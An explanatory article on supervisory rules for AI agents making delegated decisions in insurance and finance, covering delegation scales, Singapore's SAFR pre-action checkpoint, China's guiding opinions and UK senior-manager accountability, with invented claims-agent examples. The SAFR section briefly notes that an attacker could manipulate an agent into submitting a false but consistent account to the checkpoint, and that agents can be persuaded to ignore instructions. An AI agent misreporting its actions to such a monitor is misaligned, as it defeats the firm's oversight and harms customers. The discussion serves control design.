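# Supervisory rules for AI systems that make delegated decisions in insurance and finance, and the evidence that they work

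## What does it mean to delegate a decision to an AI system?

A firm delegates a decision to an AI system when it lets the system make all or part of the decision but remains responsible for the outcome. Insurers, banks and investment firms make very large numbers of decisions about other people's money, such as whether to pay a claim, what premium to charge, whom to lend to and when to sell, and software has played a part in them for decades. Supervisors, the public authorities that oversee financial firms, have responded to this delegation mainly by limiting what a system may decide without a human and by holding the firm, and in some countries also a named manager, answerable for the result.

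A hypothetical motor insurer receives 100,000 claims a year and hands them to an AI agent. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal using tools, such as a policy database and a payment system. The agent reads each form, looks up the policy, compares the photographs with the garage's estimate and checks for signs of fraud. It pays 70,000 claims, refuses 10,000 and refers 20,000 to human claims handlers. No employee looks at the 80,000 paid or refused claims before the payment or refusal letter is sent.

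The insurer has delegated more on the claims the agent pays alone than on those it refers to a handler, who decides after the agent prepares a file and perhaps a suggestion. A system's delegation level is how much it may do without a human, and supervisors have devised several scales for it. A firm may require prior approval, where a human must agree before a decision takes effect, or rely on monitoring, where humans only watch the system work and can step in.

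How much authority a system is delegated has little to do with how sophisticated its software is. A ten-line program that pays every windscreen claim under £300 would have complete authority over those claims. Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, separate the technologies by what drives them. A classical trading algorithm executes a fixed strategy, and a generative AI system produces a forecast or a report when someone prompts it. An agentic trading system would pursue objectives set by human managers, continuously watching the market, changing its strategy as conditions changed and managing its own risk controls. Their survey leaves out fixed-strategy algorithms and models that only predict, but that is no reason for a supervisor to ignore them, since a wrongly refused claim does the same damage whichever kind of program refused it. An agent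 adds a long chain of steps between the instruction and the result, and errors can occur at each step.

### How firms delegate to people

Financial firms delegated decisions long before AI, because no chief executive can read every file. An underwriter, the employee who decides which risks an insurer accepts and at what price, usually works under a written authority that lists the types of business, the largest sum insured and the terms they may offer. A claims handler may settle claims up to a certain amount and must pass larger ones to someone senior, along with some claims of any size, such as those involving serious injury or suspected fraud. Banks set similar limits on lending, so a loan officer approves small loans, a more senior officer approves larger ones, and a committee approves the largest. Managers later review a sample of the files and raise or cut each person's limits according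 to the judgement they have shown.

Insurers also delegate to other firms. A managing general agent underwrites and sells policies on an insurer's behalf, and sometimes settles the claims, while the insurer carries the risk. The contract typically sets out which risks the agent may accept, on what terms and up to what total premium. The agent sends the insurer regular lists of the policies it has sold and the claims it has paid, and the insurer may audit the agent's files or end the arrangement. The insurer remains answerable to its supervisor throughout.

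Supervisors do not consider even this long-established form of delegation settled. In October, Hughes (2026) reported in *FCA outlines next steps with delegated authority deep dive* that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) was preparing to examine such arrangements more closely, starting with a request for information.

### What carries over to software

Firms can easily apply many of their controls on employees' decisions to AI agents. An insurer can give an AI claims agent a payment limit, a list of claim types it must refer, and a log that auditors can sample. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial authorities, proposed similar controls in June 2026. TechInformed reported that the FSB suggested firms define which actions an agent may never take and which need human approval, give each agent its own documented identifier, and consider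 requiring human approval or two authorisations for transactions above a threshold. The FSB also suggested that firms might adapt their human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees".

An AI system differs from an employee in several ways, most obviously in discipline. A claims handler who pays a friend's false claim knows they may lose their job and reputation. The insurer can usefully switch off an AI claims agent or cut its limit, but there are no good grounds for relying on that prospect to make the agent careful. Penalties can reliably influence only the firm and the people who built, approved or oversee the system. An outside agent, such as a managing general agent, is a somewhat better comparison than an employee because the insurer cannot discipline that firm's staff either. But a managing general agent has its own assets and usually its own licence to lose, which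 the software does not.

Payment limits also restrict an AI system less than they restrict a human handler. A handler with a limit of £5,000 per claim can pay out only so much, because one person can settle only so many claims. The claims agent makes 70,000 payments a year, so the same limit would let it pay out up to £350 million. A firm that copies its handlers' limits into software therefore also needs a cap on the total, like the premium cap in a contract with an outside agent.

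Then there is repetition. Suppose that 100 handlers share the 100,000 claims equally, and that an ambiguous exclusion in the policy bears on 2% of them. A handler who misreads the exclusion gets 20 claims wrong in a year. If the claims agent misreads it in the same way every time, it gets 2,000 wrong. Now let any one reader, human or software, have a 5% chance of misreading the clause. The expected number of wrong decisions is 100 in both cases:

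$$100 \times 0.05 \times 20 = 0.05 \times 2{,}000 = 100$$

The number of wrong claims varies much more around that average with the agent than with the handlers. If the handlers err independently, about five of them misread the clause and the total almost always stays under 250. The agent has a 95% chance of making no such errors and a 5% chance of making 2,000. The standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically fall from the average, is about 44 wrong claims for the handlers and 436 for the agent.

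Human claims handlers' errors are not fully independent, since handlers share a manual and a trainer, and a bad memo can mislead all of them at once. When software repeats a single fault, engineers can correct it in one place once someone finds it, and the insurer can reopen every affected claim if it kept the records. The case against software on this point is therefore limited to rare, large failures and how long they continue before anyone notices.

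The same fault can also spread beyond one firm. In *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (2026) surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026 and found that 76% used models from OpenAI. In *Supervising innovation in insurance*, Petra Hielkema (2026), chair of the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), wrote that most insurers buy finished products or build on other companies' models, so a disruption or a change to one of those models could affect the whole industry. This risk seems to have no close human equivalent, because insurers' human handlers don't come from a single source that a third party could alter overnight while their authority limits stayed the same.

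### Supervisors and the force of what they publish

The two main kinds of supervision are prudential, which concerns whether a firm can stay solvent and pay what it owes, and conduct, which concerns how it treats customers and behaves in markets. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (part of the Bank of England) handles prudential supervision of insurers and banks, and the FCA handles conduct; elsewhere one authority may do both. The claims agent's errors can fall under either kind. If it overpays garages, it reduces the insurer's capital, which is a prudential matter. If it refuses valid claims, it mistreats customers but improves the insurer's finances, at least for a while, so a supervisor who looked only at solvency would see nothing wrong.

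In the EU, national authorities supervise most individual insurers, and EIOPA works to make their practice consistent. Its publications differ a good deal in force, as do those of supervisors generally:

- A binding rule creates a legal duty, and an authority can penalise a firm for breaching it. The EU's AI Act is binding, and so is its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers financial firms' technology risks and their technology suppliers.
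- Guidelines from EIOPA are weaker. National supervisors and firms must make every effort to follow them, and a national supervisor that decides against doing so must give EIOPA its reasons.
- In an opinion, EIOPA tells national supervisors how it thinks they should apply law that already exists. An opinion adds no new duty for insurers.

International bodies mostly use guidance that is even less binding. In June 2026, for example, the FSB published a consultation on 12 "sound practices". It strongly encouraged boards and senior managers to refer to them, but said it did not intend to set an international standard.

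In practice, the line between binding and non-binding rules is blurry. Financial law contains many broad duties, such as the duty to have effective risk management, and a supervisor has to decide what "effective" means for a claims agent. A firm that ignores a non-binding opinion breaks no rule, but it may have trouble explaining its controls to a supervisor who uses that opinion to interpret a binding duty.

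### Answering to a supervisor and paying a customer

A firm's accountability to its supervisor is separate from its civil liability to a customer. The supervisor can investigate an insurer's controls, order changes, restrict its business or fine it, and may act before anyone has lost money. In some regimes it can also pursue the senior manager in charge. A customer who sues over a refused claim is seeking money owed under the contract. To win, the customer generally has to show that the policy covered the loss, and the quality of the insurer's AI controls may never come up. The insurer can therefore win in court despite having poor controls, or lose even though its controls satisfy the supervisor.

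Even a system that only supplies information can create a liability. Hielkema gave the example of a customer who asks an insurer's chatbot whether the policy covers a certain kind of damage and receives a clear and reassuring yes, which is wrong. Courts have barely begun to deal with such cases, but one outside insurance suggests how they might rule. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable after its website chatbot misdescribed the refund rules for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

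Regulators, financial firms and AI vendors disagree about who should be responsible for AI. The Cambridge Centre also surveyed 130 regulators and 146 companies that sell AI to the financial sector. Among the regulators, 38% placed primary responsibility on the regulated firm, their most common answer. Only 18% of the financial firms and 16% of the vendors agreed. Both groups most often preferred to settle responsibility case by case (35% and 39%). These answers suggest that many firms deploying AI take a looser view of their own responsibility than their supervisors do, though such opinions do not release any firm from its present duties.

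### How much firms delegate today

The main source for European insurance is EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), which covers 347 insurers in 25 countries. The consultancy iason, in its *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026), puts their share of the EU market at an estimated 80% of premiums. EIOPA published the results in February 2026, but the figures describe mid-2025, since the survey opened that May with a deadline of 15 July. By then 65% of the insurers were using generative AI, and another 23% planned to within three years. Most were still at the proof-of-concept stage, according to EIOPA's announcement of the results (2026). The survey does not measure the use of older statistical models, which insurers have long used in pricing.

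Few of the reported uses involved much autonomy. The insurers described 957 uses of generative AI. *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance*, by the law firm DLA Piper (2026), reports that 84 of them, about 9%, were agentic and mostly in early development. Hielkema said that insurers were concentrating on back-office work and on "assisted" systems, which operate under human oversight. However, the other 873 uses were not necessarily assisted. A simple chatbot that meets no definition of an agent may still answer thousands of customers with nobody checking the replies.

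Agentic uses were also more common in work with customers. Of the 84, 49 were customer-facing and 35 were in the back office, although back-office work made up 64% of all uses. Agents therefore accounted for roughly 14% of customer-facing uses and 6% of the rest. This seems at odds with *Generative AI EU Market Survey*, in which two lawyers, Mitton and Smith (2026), found that insurers had limited appetite for agentic AI, particularly in dealings with customers. The likely explanation is that insurers are trying out agents in customer-facing work but giving them little power. DLA Piper's working examples are chatbots that give information about claims and systems that summarise customer calls, neither of which decides whether anyone gets paid. On this evidence, the invented claims agent was ahead of ordinary practice in 2025, though insurers expected wider use of agents in claims, underwriting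 and fraud detection within three to five years.

The Cambridge Centre's figures look far higher. Of its 352 firms, 52% were adopting agentic AI, with 29% piloting it and 23% at the more advanced stages the Centre calls scaling and transforming. Adoption was 57% among fintechs (younger, technology-based financial companies) and 45% among traditional institutions.

The two organisations counted different things, which probably explains most of the gap between 52% and 9%. The Cambridge survey counted a firm as an adopter even if it had only a single pilot, whereas the 9% is a share of uses. The Cambridge survey also came some months later, covered all of finance and relied on volunteers who rated their own progress. More than a third of the firms had 50 employees or fewer, and the Centre cautions that firms keen on AI may have been more likely to respond. The 52% figure is decent evidence that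 agents have spread quickly through the industry, but only weak evidence of how many consequential decisions they make.

Neither survey measured exposure, the number of decisions at risk. An insurer that reports one agentic use might be testing it on a few dozen claims or using it for all 100,000. Calculating an error rate from a count of AI errors requires that number.

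## How do rules set the level of decision an AI system may take alone?

In the UK and Singapore, the main documents describe levels of delegation and let each firm choose among them. China's financial regulator reserves certain final decisions for humans. Even the Chinese rules specify no amounts, so a Chinese insurer must decide how large a claim its AI agent may pay without a human claims handler.

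### Five roles for the human

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, a senior official there, to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030. His review, Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, sorts uses of AI by the role they leave to the human:

1. An operator uses AI as a tool for a defined task, such as summarising a product's terms.
2. A collaborator plans and acts together with the system, for instance by refining a comparison of savings products.
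3. A consultant gives guidance while the system leads. The system might draw up a plan for switching accounts and ask for the customer's preferences.
4. An approver authorises key steps, such as a transfer that the system has prepared.
5. An observer monitors the results while the system acts continuously within limits that someone set in advance.

The third role is the least clear. In the review's summary, the system recommends and the human decides. In its diagram, the system leads and the human only guides. In a later passage, the system carries out tasks and asks for guidance when necessary. If a firm described its claims agent as "level 3", its supervisor would not know from that label whether a human makes the decision, which is probably the first thing the supervisor would want to know.

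The scale also works better for individual decisions than for whole systems, because the claims agent in the earlier example is at one level for claims it decides alone and at another for claims it refers.

Mills associates different risks with different roles. For an operator, the main risks are inaccuracy and relying too much on the tool. An approver depends on how well the firm set the permissions and safeguards beforehand. With an observer, the harder problems are consent, accountability, audit and redress, since no human made the individual decision. Mills does not expect every use to reach the last stage, and he thinks full autonomy is unlikely to be compatible with current UK regulation.

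### Four levels of authority

Other scales are based on what the system may do. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) uses four levels (assist, recommend, act with approval and act autonomously) and applies them to five kinds of financial work.

| Work | Assist | Recommend | Act with approval | Act autonomously |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth management | Find information | Suggest an allocation | Carry out an approved rebalancing | Rebalance alone |
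| Money-laundering checks | Retrieve evidence | Suggest an outcome | Close or escalate a case | Monitor and act |
| Lending | Retrieve credit data | Suggest terms | Issue approved terms | Approve, refuse or price |
| Trading | Retrieve market data | Propose trades | Submit approved orders | Trade and adapt |
| Settlement between agents | Match records | Propose terms | Submit the settlement | Negotiate and settle |

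Han's levels are easier to apply than Mills's roles because clear tests separate the second, third and fourth levels. At the second level, the system does not carry out the action. At the third, it carries out the action after a human agrees, and at the fourth, it does so without prior agreement. The third level matches Mills's approver role and the fourth matches his observer role.

Han also proposes a test for how high a level a firm can defend. The higher the level, the more evidence the firm needs to show afterwards how the system reached a decision. Han calls any shortfall the verifiability gap:

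$$G = \max\{0,\ \rho(A) - V\}$$

Here $A$ is the authority the system exercised, $\rho(A)$ is the verification that this much authority requires, and $V$ is the verification that the firm's retained evidence can support. If a lending agent only summarises files, $\rho(A)$ is small, because a human made the decision and can explain it. If the same agent refuses loans on its own, $\rho(A)$ is much larger, although the software is identical. Neither $\rho(A)$ nor $V$ has an agreed unit, so a firm can't calculate the gap between them as it would a capital ratio. The formula is more useful as a reminder that a firm can close the gap by keeping better records or by giving the system less authority.

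A lending decision can change without the firm choosing to change it. In one of Han's experiments with credit data, a routine model refresh moved an applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to push it across the lending threshold. An auditor with only the refreshed model could not have reproduced the original refusal. When an outside company supplies the model, it may make such changes on its own schedule.

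### A checkpoint before each action

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, published a more detailed design on 3 July 2026 in a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), which it wrote with banks, payment companies and technology firms. SAFR places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. According to Fintech News Singapore, the checkpoint is meant for actions such as approving credit, submitting trading orders and settling insurance claims.

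If the claims agent proposes to pay £1,800 for a damaged bumper, it first submits a structured record, which SAFR calls a governance envelope, stating the proposed action, the reason for it and the supporting evidence. The checkpoint then confirms that the agent is on the firm's register and retrieves the rules that apply, which may come from the insurer's policies, the product's terms, regulation or a customer's instructions. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* lists the four possible results: deny, escalate, auto-execute and observe. Escalate sends the payment to a human, and observe lets it through but flags it for monitoring. Finally, the checkpoint writes the result to a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

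*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) reports that the log must contain the result, the envelope, the authority the checkpoint tested the envelope against, the rules it applied, the basis for the outcome and the time each stage took. SAFR criticizes how firms bring in humans today, describing it as "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no audit record.

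Unlike the other two scales, this design sets a level for each action instead of each system, so the same agent might pay one claim alone and wait for approval on the next. Whether £1,800 is below the limit has a definite answer, but a check on the quality of the evidence is often a matter of probability and can be wrong.

The agent also writes its own envelope. SAFR acknowledges that an attacker could manipulate an agent into submitting a false but internally consistent account. Boksic recommends comparing the envelope with an independent record of what the agent did. He writes for Treblle, which sells software for making such records, but the advice seems sound. A forged photograph of a bumper would still pass both tests, because the agent would be accurately reporting false evidence.

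Members of the industry group that developed SAFR have applied it to payments and treasury work, wealth management and client communication. Descriptions of this use are decent evidence that a firm can build such a checkpoint, but weak evidence that the checkpoint stops harmful payments.

### Which of these bind firms

None of the three scales is binding. Mills made recommendations, and the FCA's board and executive will decide what to do with them. Han's scale is an academic proposal. SAFR carries a disclaimer that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and does not anticipate future guidance or expectations (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

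Lawyers doubt that SAFR will stay optional. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it whatever its formal status, because earlier MAS frameworks written with the industry also started as voluntary and now shape MAS's conversations with firms. This is a forecast, though a reasonable one. Separate MAS guidelines already hold firms accountable for AI supplied by third parties, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reported in October.

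China's financial supervisor comes closest to setting the level itself. On 18 June 2026 the National Financial Regulatory Administration, which supervises banks and insurers, issued 32 "guiding opinions" on AI. Backer (2026), in *国家金融监督管理总局发布 《关于银行业保险业人工智能安全开发应用的指导意见》*, reproduces them in Chinese and English. Despite the mild title, the articles on risk use mandatory language, and the document directs supervisors to correct poor implementation and punish violations. Several other articles only encourage firms to act.

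The opinions classify credit approval, underwriting, claims settlement and financial transactions, among other uses, as high-risk. A firm's risk management committee must approve each such use before it starts. *Nation promotes safe AI adoption in finance* (Jiang, 2026) quotes an economist who called this the first clear definition of high-risk uses in Chinese finance. The definition may be less clear than that, because the English translation applies the list to AI in general, but the Chinese sentence can also be read as covering only generative AI. Under the narrower reading, an older statistical model that prices policies might fall outside the definition.

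Article 22 sets the limits on delegation. If an AI technology is not explainable enough, a firm may use it only as an auxiliary tool in high-risk work, and a human must take the final decision. In Han's terms, "recommend" is the highest level such a system may reach. When a firm uses a model in key decisions that affect customers' rights or have a substantial financial effect, it must also include a point of human review and keep the original data, the reasoning path and a record of any thresholds the case triggered.

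How strict this is depends on what counts as explainable enough. Under Article 21, firms must write their own explainability standards for high-risk uses, so a Chinese insurer can considerably influence whether its claims agent falls under the stricter rule. The requirement for a review point is also loose, because it doesn't specify whether a human must review a decision before it takes effect or whether every case must be reviewed. An insurer that read it as requiring prior approval of every claim would need handlers for all 100,000, while one that read it as requiring a later check on a sample would need very few.

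### What determines the level

SAFR tells firms to weigh five things when they decide what the checkpoint should do with an action: how reversible it is, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect the customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. The Chinese opinions list the importance of the business, the scale of the application, the effect on customers, the firm's reliance on the model, and the model's complexity. SAFR's factors mostly describe a single action, while China's describe a whole application, including how many decisions it makes.

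The amount of money is the easiest factor to use, since software can compare two numbers without error, but it works badly for refusals. A £500 limit on payments does not stop the AI system from refusing a £20,000 claim, which costs the insurer nothing on the day but may ruin the customer. An insurer therefore needs a separate limit for refusals, and it would be sensible to set it lower than the limit for payments.

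Mills expects retail firms to automate more where a task is routine and easy to reverse, and to keep stronger controls where an action is high in value or matters a lot to the customer. Reversibility is harder to judge than it looks. An insurer can reverse a wrong refusal at any time by paying the claim, but the error may go unnoticed if the customer trusts the refusal letter and never complains. Insurers have every reason to look for wrong payments, but may not get the money back.

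A firm can also let the agent pay a claim alone only when it reports high confidence, say at least a 95% chance that the claim is valid. This is safe only if the reported figures are well calibrated, meaning that about 95 in every 100 claims given a 95% chance are valid. Insurers can test calibration on old claims, but the results are a weaker guide to new kinds of fraud. An agent that has misread a clause may also be just as confident on every claim that the clause affects.

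Restricting an agent's access to tools is a different control from giving it instructions. An insurer might instruct its agent never to change a customer's bank details, or it might give the agent no access to the system that holds them. The agent can misunderstand an instruction, and an attacker may persuade it to ignore one. Without access, it cannot make the change, assuming the insurer has closed the other routes to the same records. Restricting access is therefore a much better way to limit the most damaging actions than instructing the agent. Charltons Quantum also distinguishes unavailable actions from merely prohibited ones.

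Firms can start from the mandates given to human portfolio managers. Tan (2026), in *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*, reports a speech in which Menon pointed out that a family office does not approve every trade by an outside manager. Menon asked why an AI agent should have looser boundaries than an experienced portfolio manager. Holding agents to the same limits seems right as a minimum but is probably too weak as a standard, because an agent can make many more decisions.

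### What a limit on each claim does

Suppose the same insurer, with 100,000 claims a year, now has an agent that pays every claim up to a limit and passes the rest to handlers. No payment is due on 1% of the claims the agent pays, and this rate is the same for claims of every size. All the figures are invented.

| | £500 limit | £5,000 limit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claims the agent pays alone each year | 60,000 | 90,000 |
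| Average payment | £250 | £900 |
| Total paid each year | £15 million | £81 million |
| Wrongly paid each year, at 1% | £150,000 | £810,000 |
| Average paid each day | about £41,000 | about £222,000 |

The expected loss from ordinary errors is the number of claims times the error rate times the average payment:

$$60{,}000 \times 0.01 \times £250 = £150{,}000$$

$$90{,}000 \times 0.01 \times £900 = £810{,}000$$

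Raising the limit tenfold makes the loss 5.4 times as large. The agent handles only 30,000 more claims, but they average £2,200 each and account for the entire £660,000 increase in the loss.

The higher limit adds less than £660,000 to the insurer's losses, because handlers would otherwise have paid those 30,000 claims and made some mistakes too. If handlers also wrongly pay 1%, the expected loss is the same and the insurer saves their time. If they wrongly pay 0.5%, moving the claims to the agent adds £330,000 a year, or £11 a claim, which may still be less than the cost of a handler's time. On ordinary errors alone, the case for a low limit depends on whether the agent is worse than the handlers it replaces.

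The stronger case for caution comes from faults that affect every claim. Suppose an update breaks the step that checks whether a policy was in force. Every payment is now suspect, and at the higher limit the agent sends out about £222,000 a day:

$$\frac{90{,}000 \times £900}{365} \approx £222{,}000$$

The amount at risk is more than a year of ordinary errors within four days and reaches about £3.1 million in two weeks, although no single payment exceeds the £5,000 limit. The limit caps the loss on each claim, but the total depends on how many claims the agent pays before someone stops it.

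The cap on total payments suggested earlier would catch only some of these faults. If the agent normally pays £222,000 a day, a daily cap of £300,000 would quickly catch a fault that doubled every payment. It would miss the broken policy check if the number and size of claims stayed normal, because the agent would still pay the usual total, but some of it would go to people with no cover. The insurer would have to examine claims to find that fault.

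How often an insurer checks for faults can matter more than the limit. With a £5,000 limit and a reliable check every day, about £222,000 is at risk before the insurer finds a fault of this kind. With a £500 limit and a weekly check, about £288,000 is at risk. A supervisor who asked only about the limit would prefer the second insurer, even though it could lose more from this fault. The comparison assumes that the checker recognises the fault on sight, which is often optimistic.

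### Raising, lowering and revoking a level

IMDA, Singapore's information technology and media authority, recommended to the Financial Stability Board that firms raise the level of decision an agent may take alone in stages. Firms would expand the agent's use by group of users, by the tools it can reach or by tier of risk, instead of giving it full autonomy from the first day. The insurer might let its agent only recommend decisions for three months, then let it pay windscreen claims up to £500, and then add other repairs if the agent's choices had matched those of good handlers.

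An agent's record on past claims is good evidence of how it handles common claims, but not of how often rare faults occur. If the agent handles 5,000 claims without a serious error, the insurer can be about 95% confident that the true rate of such errors is below roughly 3 in 5,000. This assumes that later claims resemble the earlier ones and that errors are independent, and neither assumption holds for a bad software update.

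This is the reason to take seriously Han's main recommendation that a firm renew an agent's authority whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the evidence the firm keeps changes materially, without waiting for an annual review. It is difficult to decide which changes are material. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and mid-2026, so a firm that treated every update as a new system would spend much of its time on approvals. But a firm that ignored small updates could miss a change like the one that moved a score by 0.0092. A workable compromise may be to rerun a fixed set of old cases after each update and require fresh approval only if decisions change.

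Lowering an AI system's level should be faster than raising it, and software can lower it without waiting for a meeting. In *Singapore's Rulebook for Agentic Finance*, Singh describes such an arrangement at DBS, Singapore's largest bank. If any measure of a live model's performance breaches a set threshold, the bank's systems automatically withdraw the model and run it again in a separate environment. A firm using a SAFR checkpoint could take a milder step by changing one rule so that payments the agent used to make alone go to a human.

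Revoking all of an agent's authority is technically simple. A SAFR checkpoint first checks whether the agent is on a register, so removing the agent from the register should block all its later actions. The Chinese opinions require firms to define in advance when they will make an emergency stop and to have a backup system or manual process ready.

The manual process is the expensive part. In the earlier example, 100 handlers settled 100,000 claims, or 1,000 each. An insurer that let its agent pay 90,000 claims would need about 90 handlers to replace the agent. The insurer probably chose the agent partly to avoid employing them. Without them, switching the agent off would leave around 250 customers a day waiting for money, so a manager would be tempted to keep a doubtful system running. The number of staff who could take over is therefore a practical limit on how much a firm should delegate.

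### When the customer sets the level

So far the firm has decided how much its own agent may do, but customers are starting to use agents too. Mills expects a consumer's agent to progress from giving information to comparing products, recommending one and completing the steps. As it does, the consumer would set boundaries for the agent in advance instead of approving each step. For instance, a saver might let an agent move up to £2,000 a month between accounts in the saver's own name, but forbid it to borrow.

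About one in five UK adults are already open to letting AI make financial decisions for them, according to the review's consumer research. Around 26% trust general-purpose chatbots for financial advice, but few realise that formal routes to compensation will not apply.

Boundaries like the saver's do little if the bank doesn't know about them. A customer who gives an agent their password lets it do everything they can do, and can withdraw that authority only by changing the password. In November the head of MAS, Chia Der Jiun, advised consumers against sharing their login details with agents. He explained in a speech, covered by Goh (2026) in *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief*, that a bank cannot tell whether such an agent has the customer's full authorisation or is following its instructions.

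MAS plans to address this in SAFR's second phase with a "know your agent" protocol. Through it, the bank would learn who the agent is, whom it represents, what authority and mandate it has, where it comes from and how reliable it is. The bank could then set its own terms and give the agent a dedicated channel. This should make a customer's limits enforceable and the agent's access easier to revoke, since the bank can close that channel without locking the customer out. Caixin's *China Pioneers ‘Know Your Agent’ Rules for AI Payments* (2026) reported that China's state-backed payment association introduced a mechanism of the same name in August, as an industry convention under the central bank's guidance.

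When an agent acts for a customer, the customer and the bank both set limits on what it may decide alone. MAS will test this in a trial of agents that manage companies' cash. Each company will set its agent's mandate, and the bank will set the controls and the terms for accepting each instruction, so the agent can do only what both allow. Chia also asked who is responsible if an agent transacts incorrectly or goes beyond its instructions. A record of the mandate would help show that the agent had exceeded it, but the customer, the bank and the agent's supplier could still dispute which of them should pay.

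## How is a named person made answerable for an AI decision?

The UK holds individuals as well as firms answerable when decisions go wrong. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, banks, insurers and most other financial firms give each senior manager documented responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can fine or suspend the manager, provided they can show the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. So far the regulators have applied this test to AI unchanged.

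The central duty has applied to bank managers since May 2016 and to managers of insurers since December 2018, according to Skillcast, a compliance training company. An AI system can't hold one of these posts because the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) expects to approve only humans.

### Approval, statement and map

The main guide for insurers is the PRA's *Strengthening individual accountability in insurance* (2026), a supervisory statement updated in April. An insurer must normally get a regulator's approval before someone takes up a senior management function, such as chief executive, chief risk officer or head of operations. The regulator compares the candidate's skills and experience with the post's responsibilities. Firms themselves certify less senior staff whose work could cause significant harm.

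If a manager leaves unexpectedly, a stand-in may act for 12 weeks without approval. The firm used to need the regulator's decision within that period. Since 24 April 2026 it has only had to submit an application within the 12 weeks, and the FCA lets the candidate continue until a decision arrives. Someone no regulator has assessed could therefore run an insurer's claims department, including its AI agent, for several months. The conduct rules for senior managers still apply to them.

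Each manager has a statement of responsibilities, which covers the responsibilities regulators prescribe, the business areas the manager runs, and major temporary projects such as an IT overhaul. The PRA suggests up to 300 words on each responsibility and objects to statements that read like generic job descriptions. For the claims agent, an entry would be better if it specified who sets the agent's payment and refusal limits and who can switch it off, instead of just listing "responsible for claims".

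The firm combines these statements in a management responsibilities map, which also shows reporting lines, committees and outsourced functions. The PRA expects the map to show where people make critical decisions and to leave no obvious gaps between managers' responsibilities.

Firms have up to six months to send the PRA a revised statement of a manager's responsibilities after a significant change, although they should update their own records sooner. An AI system's role can change considerably in that time. An insurer could move its AI claims agent from one manager to another in January, raise the agent's payment limit tenfold in March and not send the revised statement until June. The PRA can look beyond the documents when it decides who was in charge, so an outdated statement would not necessarily protect anyone.

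### From a refused claim to a manager

Suppose a burglar takes a customer's car keys from her hall and drives away in her £20,000 car. Her policy excludes theft when the driver left the keys in the car. The insurer's AI agent misreads the exclusion and sends her a refusal letter without any claims handler having seen the file.

The head of claims operations runs the agent day to day and reports to the claims director. The director remains accountable after delegating the work to her, and through her to the software, because the PRA holds senior people accountable for the actions of anyone they delegate to, including outside suppliers.

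However, the claims director may not be a senior manager in the legal sense. The PRA suggests that insurers consider treating claims management as a "key function", especially in general and health insurance, but the head of a key function does not always hold a senior management function. If the director is the most senior person responsible for claims, the insurer may need to get them approved under the "other overall responsibility" category. If the director reports to a chief operating officer who has overall responsibility for claims, that officer is the accountable senior manager instead.

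The FCA would probably take the lead on this refusal, since its rules forbid insurers to reject claims unreasonably. The PRA excludes claims handling from its own prescribed responsibility for outsourcing because FCA rules already cover it. Both regulators apply essentially the same statutory test, known as the duty of responsibility. A manager is guilty of misconduct if four conditions hold:

1. The person was a senior manager at the time.
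2. The firm broke a relevant requirement.
3. The manager was responsible for the activity in which the firm broke it.
4. The manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach.

The first and third are questions of fact, and the statement and the map are the obvious evidence for answering them. A minor breach is enough for the second, but the regulator must also be satisfied that action against the manager is appropriate, and one mistaken refusal would rarely justify it. The case would be much stronger if the agent had misread the exclusion in 2,000 claims while complaints accumulated for months.

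Most disputes are likely to be about the fourth condition. The regulator would ask whether the claims director had limited what the agent could refuse, arranged for someone to check a sample of refusals and acted on the complaints, not whether the director would personally have refused this claim. The test can therefore apply to a decision that no human made.

Regulators must prove that a senior manager failed to take reasonable steps, as the FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* confirms. Parliament originally required senior managers of banks to prove that they had taken such steps, but reversed this in 2016 before any regulator had used the power. The present rule helps an innocent manager with thin records, but it also gives managers a reason to keep poor records, which can make a regulator's case harder to prove. That incentive is probably weak, since a director who kept no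 records of an AI agent's refusals would struggle to argue that anyone was controlling it.

### Records that would show reasonable steps

The PRA lists examples of steps it might consider reasonable, without mentioning AI. The table applies some of them to the claims agent.

| Step the PRA might consider | Record the claims director could produce |
|---|---|
| Reviewing the area on taking up the post | A handover note on the agent's limits, known faults and supplier |
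| Enforcing and reviewing policies | Dated versions of the payment and refusal limits, with reasons for each change |
| Managing delegation | Written approval of each increase in the agent's authority, with the test results |
| Obtaining and questioning management information | Monthly figures on refusals, complaints and reversed decisions, with the director's questions and the replies |
| Seeking expert advice or assurance | A validation report by someone independent of the supplier |
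| Providing adequate resources | Evidence that enough handlers could check refusals or take over |
| Responding to a continuing breach | Times when staff found the fault and stopped the agent, and a list of reopened claims |

The PRA may also collect board minutes, emails, telephone recordings and correspondence with regulators. It says its examples are neither minimum standards nor safe harbours, so a director who produces every record in the table might still lose a case. It also promises to judge managers by the circumstances at the time, without hindsight.

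An agent's own log would fill few of these rows. It might show exactly why the agent refused each of 10,000 claims, which would help the insurer correct them, but it would not show that the director had read a report or asked a question. Aveni, which sells AI to financial firms, advises the responsible manager to approve an agent's deployment in writing and list the controls they relied on. Aveni has a commercial interest in the subject, but the advice is sensible because a signature given before launch is far better evidence than an explanation written after an investigation begins.

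More documentation does not always give a director more control. If a monthly report showed that refusals had doubled and the director filed it without asking why, the report would be evidence against the director.

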